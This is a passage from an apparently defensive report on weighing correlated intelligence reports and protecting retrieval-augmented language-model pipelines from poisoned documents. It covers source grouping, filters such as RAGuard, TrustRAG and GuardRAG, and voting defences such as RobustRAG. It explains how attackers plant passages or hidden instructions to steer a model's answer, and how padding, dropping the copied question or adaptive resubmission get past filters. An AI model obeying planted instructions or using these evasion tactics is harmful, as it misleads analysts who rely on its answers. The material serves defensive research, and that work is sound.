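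An adversary lies on purpose, unlike bookstores that make careless mistakes. Dong and colleagues simulated this by adding groups of liars to 25 ordinary sources, with all the liars giving the same false answer to a chosen question. When they copied everything from one leader, even 1,000 of them could not change the result. But four were enough when the leader was right about everything else and the others sometimes gave random answers instead of copying the leader. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to change five facts. Detection by shared errors therefore works best against adversaries who lie often and worst against one well-chosen lie among true reports, which was how the double agents of the Second World War operated.

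*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that shared errors also fail as a clue to copying when the original source is very accurate, because there are few errors to share. The survey adds that copying can be indirect, as when two sources copy a third that isn't in the collection. Dong and colleagues' method can still detect that the two sources depend on each other, but it can't identify the source they both copied.

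### What grouping does to a language model

The grouping still matters even when the summariser weighs the evidence, because the model responds to how many separate records it sees. Liu and colleagues measured this by changing the boundaries between records while keeping the words the same.

The experiment used 66 claims from a collection of debates and 138 questions with conflicting answers on the web. The false split test gave the model 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. The false merge test gave it 40 words from each of four sources, either as four records or as one. The prompts also contained material for the other side. The outcome was the probability the model gave to the answer the 160 words supported when it had to choose between that answer and its opposite.

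Across four small open models, false splits raised that probability by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points, and false merges lowered it by 9.13 to 31.79 points. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the debate claims first, then the web questions.

| Model | Points gained by a false split | With matched layout | Points lost by a false merge | With matched layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
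| Qwen3-8B | 26.4 / 25.2 | 5.9 / 8.3 | 25.2 / 24.7 | 11.3 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 / 24.4 | 1.2 / 10.0 | 31.8 / 31.6 | 7.5 / 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.5 / 10.3 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 9.1 / 10.1 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 / 25.2 | 6.5 / 3.2 | 31.2 / 26.7 | 2.3 / 1.5 |

The columns headed "matched layout" come from a stricter test. Four records need more headers and labels than one, and these might influence the model on their own. The researchers gave the one-record and four-record versions the same six slots, with the same labels and total length, and left some slots empty. The effects shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points. All 16 still went in the expected direction, but four were too uncertain to rule out zero. Much of the original effect therefore came from the layout. The layout effect still matters to a pipeline team, because a false split in practice also adds the extra headers.

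In another test, the 160 words were four retellings of one marketing brief for an invented product. Presenting them as separate records moved three of the models towards the product, by 9.66 to 27.44 points, and moved Mistral-7B away from it by 4.44. The order of the records could matter more. With four independent sources, separating the records raised Qwen3-8B's probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order, so a fixed adjustment could not correct for the effect.

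*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences when models were given the same study through several routes, such as its conclusion and a table entry. Qwen3-4B was 7.5 points more confident in the claim when five routes led to one study than when only one route did. Five routes to five different studies added only another 0.4 points. GPT-5-mini responded more sensibly, losing 4.5 points of confidence with the repeated routes and gaining 8.0 when the studies were distinct.

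When software combined routes with the same origin before passing them to the model, the repeats had almost no effect and distinct studies still counted. Training an agent to avoid revisiting the same evidence was less successful. Wang and colleagues' agent repeated itself less but also stopped searching earlier, and in one setting it found only about a third of the available sources, down from more than four-fifths before training. An agent like this might avoid the six websites but stop searching before it reached the satellite image.

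These are all small models, so the numbers will differ for the models a service would use now, but the case for grouping reports in advance doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The team can check a grouping step and a multiplication directly, whereas it would have to measure how every new model responds to repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that some models even favour paraphrased repeats over independent evidence.

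### Sixteen reports from one document

Counting each root once assumes that a second report from the same root adds nothing. That is right for a copied post, but too strict if two people independently study the same satellite image, since one may notice something the other missed. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, worked out how much such rereading is worth. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many.)

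Bara had a small language model read short memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each memo contained three figures that the model had to combine to estimate the total. The memos were slightly wrong about the companies, as real documents often are, and the model sometimes made mistakes too. Having the model reread a memo can average out some of the model's mistakes, but it can't correct errors in the memo.

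The experiment compared two ways of combining the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive method treated every report as a separate observation, while the provenance method accounted for which reports came from the same memo. Across 300 companies, the naive range contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one report, 40% with 16 reports from one memo, and 26% with 32. The provenance range contained it 86% of the time with 16 reports from one memo. When each of the 16 reports came from a different memo, the figure was 93% for both methods, so the naive method's problem was counting one memo 16 times rather than the number of reports.

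A separate simulation without a language model gave 52% for the naive method and 95% for the provenance method at 16 reports. The provenance method did worse with the real model because the model tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its errors on the same memo. Bara added a correction for this, estimated from other companies, and the range then contained the truth 94–95% of the time. Bara decided to test the correction only after seeing the simpler method fall short, so the correction needs to be confirmed on new data.

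Rereading also gained little accuracy in Bara's estimates. On revenues of around 500, a single report was typically off by about 87. If the model's mistakes had been independent from one reading to the next, unlimited readings would have reduced this error to about 50, which was the memo's own error. Because the mistakes were so similar, unlimited readings would only have reduced it to about 79. Running one model over the same satellite image ten times is therefore a poor substitute for a second image.

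For reports that partly overlap, Bara gives a formula that Wu also uses. If *m* reports share a root, they count as *m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)) independent reports, where *ρ* is the correlation between the reports' errors (0 for full independence, 1 for pure copies). Six pure copies count as one report. If each website had also phoned somebody at the port, *ρ* might be 0.5, and the six articles would count as 1.7 reports, which would raise the estimate from 27% to 33%. The formula is exact only for bell-shaped errors that are all equally correlated. For news articles it is a rough guide, and someone still has to choose *ρ*.

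### When the text doesn't reveal the root

Suppose two reports each have a 70% chance of being right, and both place the battery at the port. With no other evidence and even prior odds, the chance that the battery is there is 70% if the second report is a copy and about 84% if it is independent. Bara uses this example to prove that no method can always give the right answer from the reports alone. The wording might be identical in both cases, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least 7 points in one of them.

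Similarity still has some use, but it can fail badly. In another experiment, Bara varied the wording of four reports independently of the number of memos behind them, and a program grouped the reports by comparing embeddings. Making the wording more varied increased the average number of groups the program found by 1.4, while increasing the number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.04. No similarity threshold kept both false splits and false merges low. At the best compromise, the worse of the two error rates was 85%. Bara designed this as a stress test, with standard texts substituted for the model's own explanations, so ordinary reports should be easier to group. However, an adversary with a language model could produce reports close to those in the stress test with fairly little effort.

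The missing information has to come from outside the text, for example from collection logs or the people involved. In the port case, the most valuable question for the partner service is whether its informant saw the launchers or heard about them, and if he heard about them, from whom. A partner that won't identify the informant may still be willing to say whether he relied on press reports. Bara suggests that cryptography might one day let two services prove that their reports have separate origins without revealing them, but regards this as an open problem.

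People can also lie about where their information came from. If independent reports carry more weight, anyone who wants influence has a reason to hide copying. A provenance record shows only the connections that somebody declared or software detected, so it can't prove that there are no others.

### Separate observers under one controller

Even a complete record of which reports draw on others can miss the most dangerous connection between them. A correspondent and an informant may each describe what they saw, without copying, while the same adversary controls both. German officers in the Second World War had this problem when they compared reports from agents who all worked for one British committee. An adversary may also be able to deceive honest observers without controlling them. For example, two people could see the same inflatable decoy launcher on a quay and both report it as real.

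The formula for a captured source extends to a group. Let *p* be the probability that one adversary controls all the sources in the group and makes every one of them report a battery. If nobody controls them, let *T* be the probability that they all report a battery when there is one, and *F* the probability that they all do so when there isn't. Their joint likelihood ratio is:

((1 − *p*)*T* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*F* + *p*)

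As with a single source, the ratio can't exceed 1/*p*, however many sources agree.

The real ratio can be much lower. Suppose each honest source reports a battery 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, and *p* is 0.01. Starting from a 20% prior, the result is:

| Sources that all report a battery | Joint ratio if independent | Joint ratio with a 1% chance of common control | Chance of a battery with that 1% risk |
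|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 49% |
| 2 | 16 | 13.0 | 76% |
| 4 | 256 | 35.9 | 90% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 26.8 | 87% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 11.6 | 74% |

After four sources, further agreement lowers the estimate. Honest sources sometimes miss things, so even if a battery were there, ten of them would all report it only about one time in nine, while ten controlled sources would all report it every time. The decline assumes the analyst would also have heard from any source that saw nothing. If she hears only from people who claim a sighting, their agreement is less suspicious, but the limit of 1/*p* still applies.

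*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. It used published error rates for witnesses and assumed a 1% chance that a badly run line-up pushed every witness towards the suspect. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the outset, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of a biased line-up, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court had to acquit a defendant if it unanimously condemned him to death.

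In the port case, suppose an honest newspaper correspondent reports a battery with probability 0.6 when there is one and 0.2 when there isn't, and an honest informant does so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the two sources are independent, their joint likelihood ratio is 12. A 10% chance that one adversary controls both, and makes them report a battery whether or not there is one, would reduce that ratio to 3.9. With the other ratios unchanged, the chance of a battery falls from 27% to 11%.

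As with a single source, the service has to estimate that 10% from evidence outside the reports, such as who owns the newspaper and whether the same officials could put pressure on both men. If common control seems plausible, a third witness from the same port adds little. A source that this adversary would struggle to reach, such as an intercepted order from the battery's own unit, would be worth much more.

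## Screening documents for signs of manipulation

Ratings and grouping depend on knowing something about where a report came from. A document filter examines the text itself, so a pipeline can use one on text from an unfamiliar website. Most filters run between retrieval and summarising, where they score each passage for how suspicious it looks and remove those above a threshold.

A filter's *miss rate* is the share of poisoned documents it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean documents it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more poisoned documents but also flags more clean ones. The *operating point* is the threshold a team uses, together with the two error rates it produces.

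### What filters look for

Some filters flag improbable wording. A language model estimates the probability of each word in a passage from the words before it, and *perplexity* measures how badly it predicts them. If the model typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Attackers sometimes swap words in a text until a search engine ranks it highly, which tends to produce gibberish with a high perplexity. But a false article written by a language model is usually fluent. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of clean and poisoned documents overlapped considerably.

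Near-duplicate filters compare hashes or embeddings, and they have trouble with reworded copies, just as they do when a team groups reports by root. Cluster filters, which handle rewording better, group the retrieved passages by meaning and flag tight groups as suspicious, because an attacker who writes five passages to answer one question tends to make them alike. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned documents were closer to each other than to clean ones in 896 of 900 test cases. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole store and discards documents too close to the centre of their cluster.

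A contradiction filter uses a model to check which passages conflict, then keeps the largest consistent set, which is close to taking a majority vote. In the port case, it would probably keep the eight reports of a battery and discard the official's denial and the satellite image, so the analyst would never learn that the evidence conflicts.

Other filters detect machine-written style. Such style is weak evidence that a report is false, because many honest outlets now write with language models. If the pipeline translated the regional newspaper's article, the filter has to be run on the original, or it will detect the pipeline's own translation.

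### RAGuard

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, combine improbable wording with similarity to the question. Their filter, RAGuard, retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, so that clean passages are more likely to be among them. It splits each passage into two halves and computes a perplexity score for each half:

score = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(word | earlier words), for a half with *n* words

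RAGuard flags a passage if any of three tests gives an unusual result:

- The difference between the two halves' scores is unusually large in either direction, as it might be if an attacker had joined two different texts.
- The higher of the two scores is unusually high.
- The passage is unusually similar to the question, as it might be if an attacker had written it to be retrieved.

RAGuard counts a result as unusual if it falls in the most extreme 2.5% at one end of the range for a sample of 1,000 documents from the store. The difference test checks both ends and the other tests check one each, so RAGuard could flag up to 10% of clean passages by design. It removes the flagged passages and gives the summariser the best five that remain.

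As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the similarity test sets its threshold using a random sample of documents. Most of those documents are about other subjects, so almost anything a search returns would look unusually similar to the question. The low false-positive rates they report suggest that they set the threshold some other way. A team that builds its own version should set the threshold using clean passages that searches have retrieved.

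Across five datasets and four kinds of attack, RAGuard missed at most 8.5% of poisoned passages and flagged about 2–10% of clean ones. Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the combined miss rate is no more than the three tests' miss rates multiplied together. If each test missed 30% of poisoned passages, the three together would miss at most 2.7%. But multiplying the rates requires the tests to fail independently, and a fluent article will tend to pass both perplexity tests. If the same 30% of poisoned passages passed every test, the combined miss rate would still be 30%.

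### TrustRAG

In the first of its two stages, TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster whose members are very similar. It also measures how many words the members share in the same order, so that it doesn't remove clean passages grouped with a single planted one.

In the second stage, a language model writes down information about the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that seem irrelevant or false, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. The whole process takes roughly twice as long as ordinary retrieval and answering.

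The table shows how often an attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Planted documents per question | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Planted documents form a cluster only when there are several of them, so most of the protection against a single one comes from the model's own knowledge. The model could answer 70% of these questions without retrieving anything. With both stages running, it answered 83% correctly even with five planted documents per question, and many of those answers must have come from memory.

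This should work much less well for questions about recent events, which the model's training data doesn't cover. The model may have learned from older data that the port had no air defences, and reject the correspondent's true report because it conflicts with that data.

Estimates of TrustRAG's false positive rate vary widely. Cheng and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own filter, found that it flagged 55% of clean passages on Natural Questions during one attack and 21% with no attack. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran the released code for the clustering stage and found that it removed 12%.

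### When honest reports agree

Cluster filters rely on clean documents being varied. GuardRAG removes near-identical passages and groups the rest. It scores each group of three or more passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, a measure of its size, and a measure of how tightly packed it is, then deletes the highest-scoring group. In tests with five planted passages per question, it removed 87–100% of the poisoned passages retrieved and 0–10% of the clean ones, depending on the attack and dataset.

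In the port case, GuardRAG might delete all six website articles if each had reworded the anonymous post. The estimated chance of a battery would then fall from 27%, where grouping counts the six copies as one report, to 20%, where they count as none. Deleting the copies would do little harm, but three honest witnesses to the same launchers could also produce a group of similar, relevant reports, and deleting those would do a lot of harm.

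*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for a different filter, TRACE, which calculates which words in the retrieved passages most influence the model's answer and raises an alert if the same influential words appear in several passages. TRACE raised a false alarm for 13% of questions on ordinary clean passages, and for 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 questions, but one would expect a rise given how TRACE works. TRACE also shows which words triggered the alert. These are often the attacker's planted answer, which gives an analyst something specific to check.

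An adversary could also use a cluster filter to discredit an honest source. If the adversary published four reworded copies of the correspondent's true article, the filter might delete the original along with the copies.

### How the tests were built

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents. In eight, they could verify that the poisoned documents contained the target question word for word. This practice comes from PoisonedRAG, whose released code puts the question in front of each planted passage. In another five, the poison had a different recognisable feature, such as passages of an unusual length or a false statement repeated up to ten times. In two, the poison did not contain the question, and the published material on the other six was not enough to tell.

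Twelve of the 21 papers gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. A miss rate means little without a false-positive rate, because a filter can get a miss rate of zero by deleting every document.

Kumar and Sahaym then ran ten defences on the same retrieved passages. For Natural Questions, they used the PoisonedRAG team's planted texts with and without the question in front, and changed nothing else. The table shows some of the results.

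| Filter | Poison missed, with question | Clean flagged | Poison missed, without question | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Contradiction filter | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
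| Search for the question's exact words | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

Removing the question from the poisoned passages raised RAGuard's miss rate from 0.191 to 0.763. The attacker loses little by leaving it out, because the search still retrieved 93% of the shortened passages. But Kumar and Sahaym expect that share to be lower in a store of millions of documents.

The last row is a simple text search, included for comparison. When the poisoned passages began with the question, it caught all of them and flagged fewer clean passages than RAGuard or TrustRAG did. A near-perfect score on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that a filter can do more than a text search. The test is also unrealistic, because nobody planting a story about the port has any reason to begin it with the analyst's exact question.

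TrustRAG's clustering remained effective because the attack still planted five similar passages per question. Planting several passages is part of how PoisonedRAG works, but an adversary can choose to plant just one.

Kumar and Sahaym's findings do not establish that RAGuard's published results depended on the copied question. RAGuard's original evaluation is one of six they could not classify, and it did report false-positive rates. Their own version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of the poison even with the question in place, compared with 3.8% in the original tests on Natural Questions.

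### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with AUROC, the probability that the filter scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect filter gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the threshold for flagging documents no longer separates poisoned documents from clean ones.

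Suppose a filter gives clean documents scores of 0.01 to 0.05 and poisoned ones 0.90 to 0.99, and the team sets the threshold at 0.5. An attacker then changes the style of the poisoned documents, and their scores drop to between 0.10 and 0.30. The AUROC is still 1 because every poisoned document still scores higher than every clean one. But the filter now misses all the poisoned documents because none reaches 0.5, although a threshold of 0.07 would have caught them.

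Something similar happened to a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. In their medical collection, the poisoned documents were much shorter than the clean ones, and the filter caught them all. They then padded the poisoned documents with words from genuine documents in scrambled order. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the filter now missed 98.6% of the poison at its normal threshold. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%. The filter had learned to treat short documents as poison, so the padding made it more likely to classify a poisoned document as safe. In a separate run on the same padded documents, leaving length out of the filter's inputs cut the miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6%.

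The scrambled padding was meant to change the length without adding meaning. It would not fool a person, and a plain perplexity filter caught all of it. Padding with ordinary sentences from the collection is more realistic, and when it was used, the trained filter missed 98.5%, RAGuard 51.9% and the perplexity filter 36.1%.

Adjusting the threshold can't always make a filter effective. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question from RAGuard's test, its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Even with the threshold adjusted to flag 5% of clean passages, RAGuard missed 79.6% of the poisoned ones, because it had lost much of the information that separated the two. A team therefore needs to know how often its filter flags clean passages and misses poisoned ones at its own threshold, and whether a different threshold would improve those rates.

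The study has substantial limits, most of which Kumar and Sahaym state themselves. They used only one search model and four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 test questions for each collection. They wrote the poison for three of the collections from published templates. They also wrote their own versions of seven published defences, and an error in one had produced a badly wrong result in an earlier draft. They propose using the copied question and the document lengths to predict where filters will look nearly perfect, but the predicted direction was wrong for 40 of 90 individual combinations of collection, attack and defence. They didn't test whether filters can distinguish poison from a legitimate correction, which matters a lot when reports change daily. The result for the copied question is the most reliable, because it uses the original attackers' text and a single deletion.

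Their own filter did badly against an adaptive attacker, who could submit each document up to 500 times with small changes and learn each time whether it got through. Eventually, 97.7% of the documents did. Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard withstood two adaptive attacks that they designed themselves. Screening has also failed for training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model trained on it behave badly.

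### Why most flags are wrong

Even a filter with known, stable error rates will mostly flag clean documents if poison is rare enough. Suppose a store holds 10,000 documents, 50 of them poisoned, and the filter misses 30% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 35 poisoned documents and about 500 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
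| Poisoned | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Clean | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |

If a store holds 10,000 documents, 50 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 70% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag about 533 documents, of which only 35 (7%) would be poisoned. Catching all 50 would raise that share only to 9%, because most of the flags are false positives from the 9,950 clean documents. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 41%. At five minutes per document, reviewing the original filter's flags would take about 44 hours, and 15 poisoned documents would still be in the store.

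A flag is still useful evidence. Screening flags 70% of poisoned documents and 5% of clean ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a document is poisoned by 14. In this store, that raises the probability from 0.5% to about 7%.

A flag from this filter is more likely to be right when a larger share of the documents is poisoned. An adversary who cares about the port will concentrate on documents about the port. If one in ten of those is poisoned, a flag raises the probability that a document is poisoned from 10% to 61%. Many published tests use sets of ten passages in which five are poisoned, and 93% of the filter's flags would be right at that rate. A much smaller percentage of flags would be right across a team's whole archive, where poisoned documents are rarer.

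### What to do with a flagged report

A pipeline can block a flagged report, reduce its weight or send it to a person. If the filter flags the regional newspaper's article about the battery, the analyst can use the probability that the article is poisoned as *p* in the formula for a captured source. The correspondent's accuracy and the weights of the other reports stay the same.

| Treatment of the article | Chance of a battery |
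|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 27% |
| Reduce its weight, if 1 document in 200 is poisoned | 24% |
| Reduce its weight, if 1 in 10 is poisoned | 13% |
| Block it | 11% |

Blocking every flagged document throws away a lot of honest reporting in a store where only 7% of flags are right. It also lets an adversary who learns how to trigger the filter silence a source. Blocking makes more sense for a document that contains hidden instructions to the summariser, since those instructions can do harm whatever weight the document's claims are given.

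Reducing the weight uses the evidence in proportion to its strength, but the team has to estimate how common poisoning is, and the two estimates in the table lead to answers of 24% and 13%. As with counting roots, ordinary software should apply the weight, not the language model.

Kumar and Sahaym give a rule for choosing between passing and blocking a document. Let *r* be the harm from passing a poisoned document divided by the harm from blocking a clean one. If *p* is the probability that the document is poisoned, the expected harm is *p* × *r* from passing it and 1 − *p* from blocking it, measured in units of the harm from blocking a clean document. The rule is therefore to block when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *r*). For example, a document with a 7% chance of being poisoned passes if *r* is 10, which gives a threshold of about 9%, but is blocked if *r* is 20, which lowers the threshold to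 about 5%.

Human review is worthwhile when its expected loss is lower than that of either passing or blocking the document. Consider a case where passing a poisoned document is 10 times as bad as blocking a clean one (*r* = 10) and the document has a 7% chance of being poisoned (*p* = 7%). If wrongly blocking one document counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.7 for passing and 0.93 for blocking. A review with a loss of 0.3 is better than either, if the reviewer gets the answer right. Kumar and Sahaym only simulated this step, using the correct labels, so their study provides no evidence about how accurate real reviewers would be.

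A service can't review 533 documents for every question, so it should start with those that could change the answer. The newspaper article can move the estimate from 11% to 27%, and a phone call to the newsroom might show whether its correspondent exists. Reviewing one of the six website articles would help very little, because the other five repeat the same post.

### Filters and blocked sites in web research

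Zhang and colleagues also tried several defences for their web research agents, which had repeated planted text from pages that anyone can edit. They compared 300 search snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. The planted text lowered perplexity, meaning that a language model found the snippets more predictable, so a filter that removed improbable wording would have removed genuine snippets more often than planted ones. Removing the most predictable snippets instead would not have helped much, since the AUROC was only 0.675. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, scored 0.650.

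Asking a language model to check every retrieved snippet would have added 33–61% to the number of model calls the agents made. Checking only the pages that users can edit would have added 7–11%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted snippets the model would catch.

The researchers also checked the finished reports for signs of manipulation. A poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. This is partly because the comparison reports answered different questions. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. But an analyst wouldn't have a clean version for comparison, and one added sentence hardly changes a long report.

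The simplest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, for one agent, Co-STORM, and reran all 176 questions. The agent did not search further to replace the blocked pages, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

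The paper's abstract describes blocking as degrading the reports, but the losses are small. Zhang and colleagues point out that the grades mainly reflect how well the model writes, so they could fail to reflect the loss of first-hand accounts that only users post. That loss could be serious for an intelligence service, because the first photograph of a launcher on a quay may well appear on social media.

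Blocking also misses copies on other sites. If the anonymous post about the battery was on Reddit, blocking Reddit would remove the post but leave the six websites that repeat it. The pipeline would also lose the one page that shows where all six got the story.

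## Limiting how far one source can move the answer

A filter will sometimes miss bad documents, so other defences are designed to limit how much each one can do if a few get through. An ordinary summariser reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it treats the rest. If the model reads each passage on its own, a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from that passage.

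### Reading passages separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, the best-known system of this kind. The system normally asks the model the same question ten times, each time with a different passage. If a passage contains nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know", and the system drops that answer.

When the question has fixed options, each remaining answer counts as a vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways.

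The first method uses keywords. The program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating a word. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the keywords that reach a threshold, without seeing the passages again. For short answers, the threshold was three answers or a fifth of them, whichever was smaller. With ten answers, a keyword has to appear in two, but with five or fewer it needs only one, so a planted word can still reach the final step.

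In the second way, RobustRAG adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word across the separate readings. It picks the word with the highest total, then repeats this for the word after. One planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. For long texts, if the top word doesn't lead the second by a set minimum, RobustRAG uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

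### When a vote is safe

Suppose the leading answer has *a* votes, the runner-up has *b*, and an adversary alters *k* passages. Each alteration can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The leader is therefore certain to stay ahead if:

*a* − *b* > 2*k*

Each added passage only gives the runner-up one more vote, so the leading answer survives *k* added passages if it leads by more than *k* votes. But if the pipeline always reads ten passages, each added passage also pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the lead using only the honest passages that remain.

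An analyst can also apply the rule to a final tally. If she suspects that an adversary altered up to *k* passages, undoing those alterations would change the lead by at most 2*k*, so a lead of more than 2*k* means the honest tally had the same winner. She doesn't need to know which passages the adversary altered or what they said before. However, this only rules out that the adversary changed the winner, which can still be wrong if most honest sources are mistaken.

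### The vote in the port case

| What counts as one vote | Battery | No battery | Lead | Alterations the result withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A root | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A root, if the newspaper and the human source share one | 2 | 2 | 0 | No winner |

Altering one report or root can shift the lead by two. The result looks safe against two altered reports because they could reduce the six-report lead by only four. But the lead is only one when roots are counted, so a single altered root could reverse the result.

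The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the first count treats the six reports based on the anonymous post as separate. An adversary who invented the post would have changed all six at once, three times as many as the guarantee allows. If the post had denied that the battery was there, the count would have been two to eight. A limit on the number of altered reports is only meaningful if each alteration takes the adversary separate effort. The pipeline therefore has to group reports by root before it votes, and any mistake in the grouping affects the guarantee. Even a count of roots overstates the protection if one adversary controls both the newspaper and the informant.

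A vote also ignores the strength of the evidence, so it limits the influence of the best source as much as any other. Three of the five roots indicate that the battery is at the port, so a vote would conclude that it is there. The analyst used the same five roots and calculated a chance of only 27%, because she started at 20% and gave the satellite image far more weight than the anonymous post.

Her own method can also limit a source's influence, because a source with a probability *p* of capture can't multiply the odds by more than 1/*p*. She can also recalculate the estimate without each root in turn. Leaving out the satellite image would raise the estimate from 27% to 75%, and leaving out the human source would lower it to 9%, so those two sources are most worth checking.

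### What RobustRAG gains and costs

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 news questions, 100 questions from Natural Questions and 50 short biographies. They planted one passage among ten, and it contained either an instruction to give a false answer or false text supporting one. They also calculated a *certified* score, which is the lowest score that one planted passage could cause, whatever it contained. The table gives the results for Llama 2, a small and now old model. Scores for questions are the percentage answered correctly, and a language model graded the biographies out of 100.

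| Task | Method | No attack | Planted instruction | Planted false text | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | Ordinary | 61 | 1 | 9 | None |
| | Keywords | 64 | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| | Word probabilities | 61 | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 57 | 2 | 33 | None |
| | Keywords | 56 | 55 | 55 | 31 |
| | Word probabilities | 53 | 51 | 51 | 36 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 72 | 18 | 42 | None |
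| | Keywords | 62 | 59 | 63 | 46 |
| | Word probabilities | 71 | 68 | 68 | 39 (estimated) |

In question answering, one planted instruction nearly always defeated the ordinary pipeline, while RobustRAG lost at most two points. The certified scores are much lower because they cover every possible planted passage. A stronger attack would probably do more damage than the two tested, but it can't reduce the score below the certified one.

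Clean accuracy fell slightly for questions and more for biographies, where the keyword method lost ten points. With another small model, Mistral 7B, the word-probability method lost seven points on the news questions. Reading the passages three at a time removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, since one planted passage then corrupts its whole group. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary pipeline. The increase was less than tenfold because each reading covers only one passage.

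The guarantee assumes the adversary controls no more than a set number of the retrieved passages. It also requires useful honest passages to outnumber planted ones, so it falls to zero when five of the ten retrieved passages are planted. Altering an existing passage is a stronger attack than adding one, as expected from the voting rule. With Mistral, the keyword method's certified accuracy on news questions was 38% against one added passage and 28% against one altered passage.

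Ten passages can also provide far fewer than ten useful votes. In similar tests using Google results, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that only 19–31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. If two of ten passages give the right answer and the rest give none, the lead is two, which is too small to withstand one altered passage. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that this kind of defence needs many good documents, each sufficient to answer the question alone, and that a separate model call for each one is often too expensive.

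Separate reading also seems to leave a good deal of risk when the planted text is well written. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one fluent document per question and got the system to give the false answer for 57.5% of Natural Questions. Combining defences at the search and answering steps, including separate reading, reduced attack success to 25.6%, but the system took six times as long.

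### Adding rank and contradictions

ReliabilityRAG also starts by drawing one answer from each document, but it uses the answers to choose which documents the summariser will read together. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The program then builds a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins any two whose answers contradict each other. It chooses the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the highest-ranked documents.

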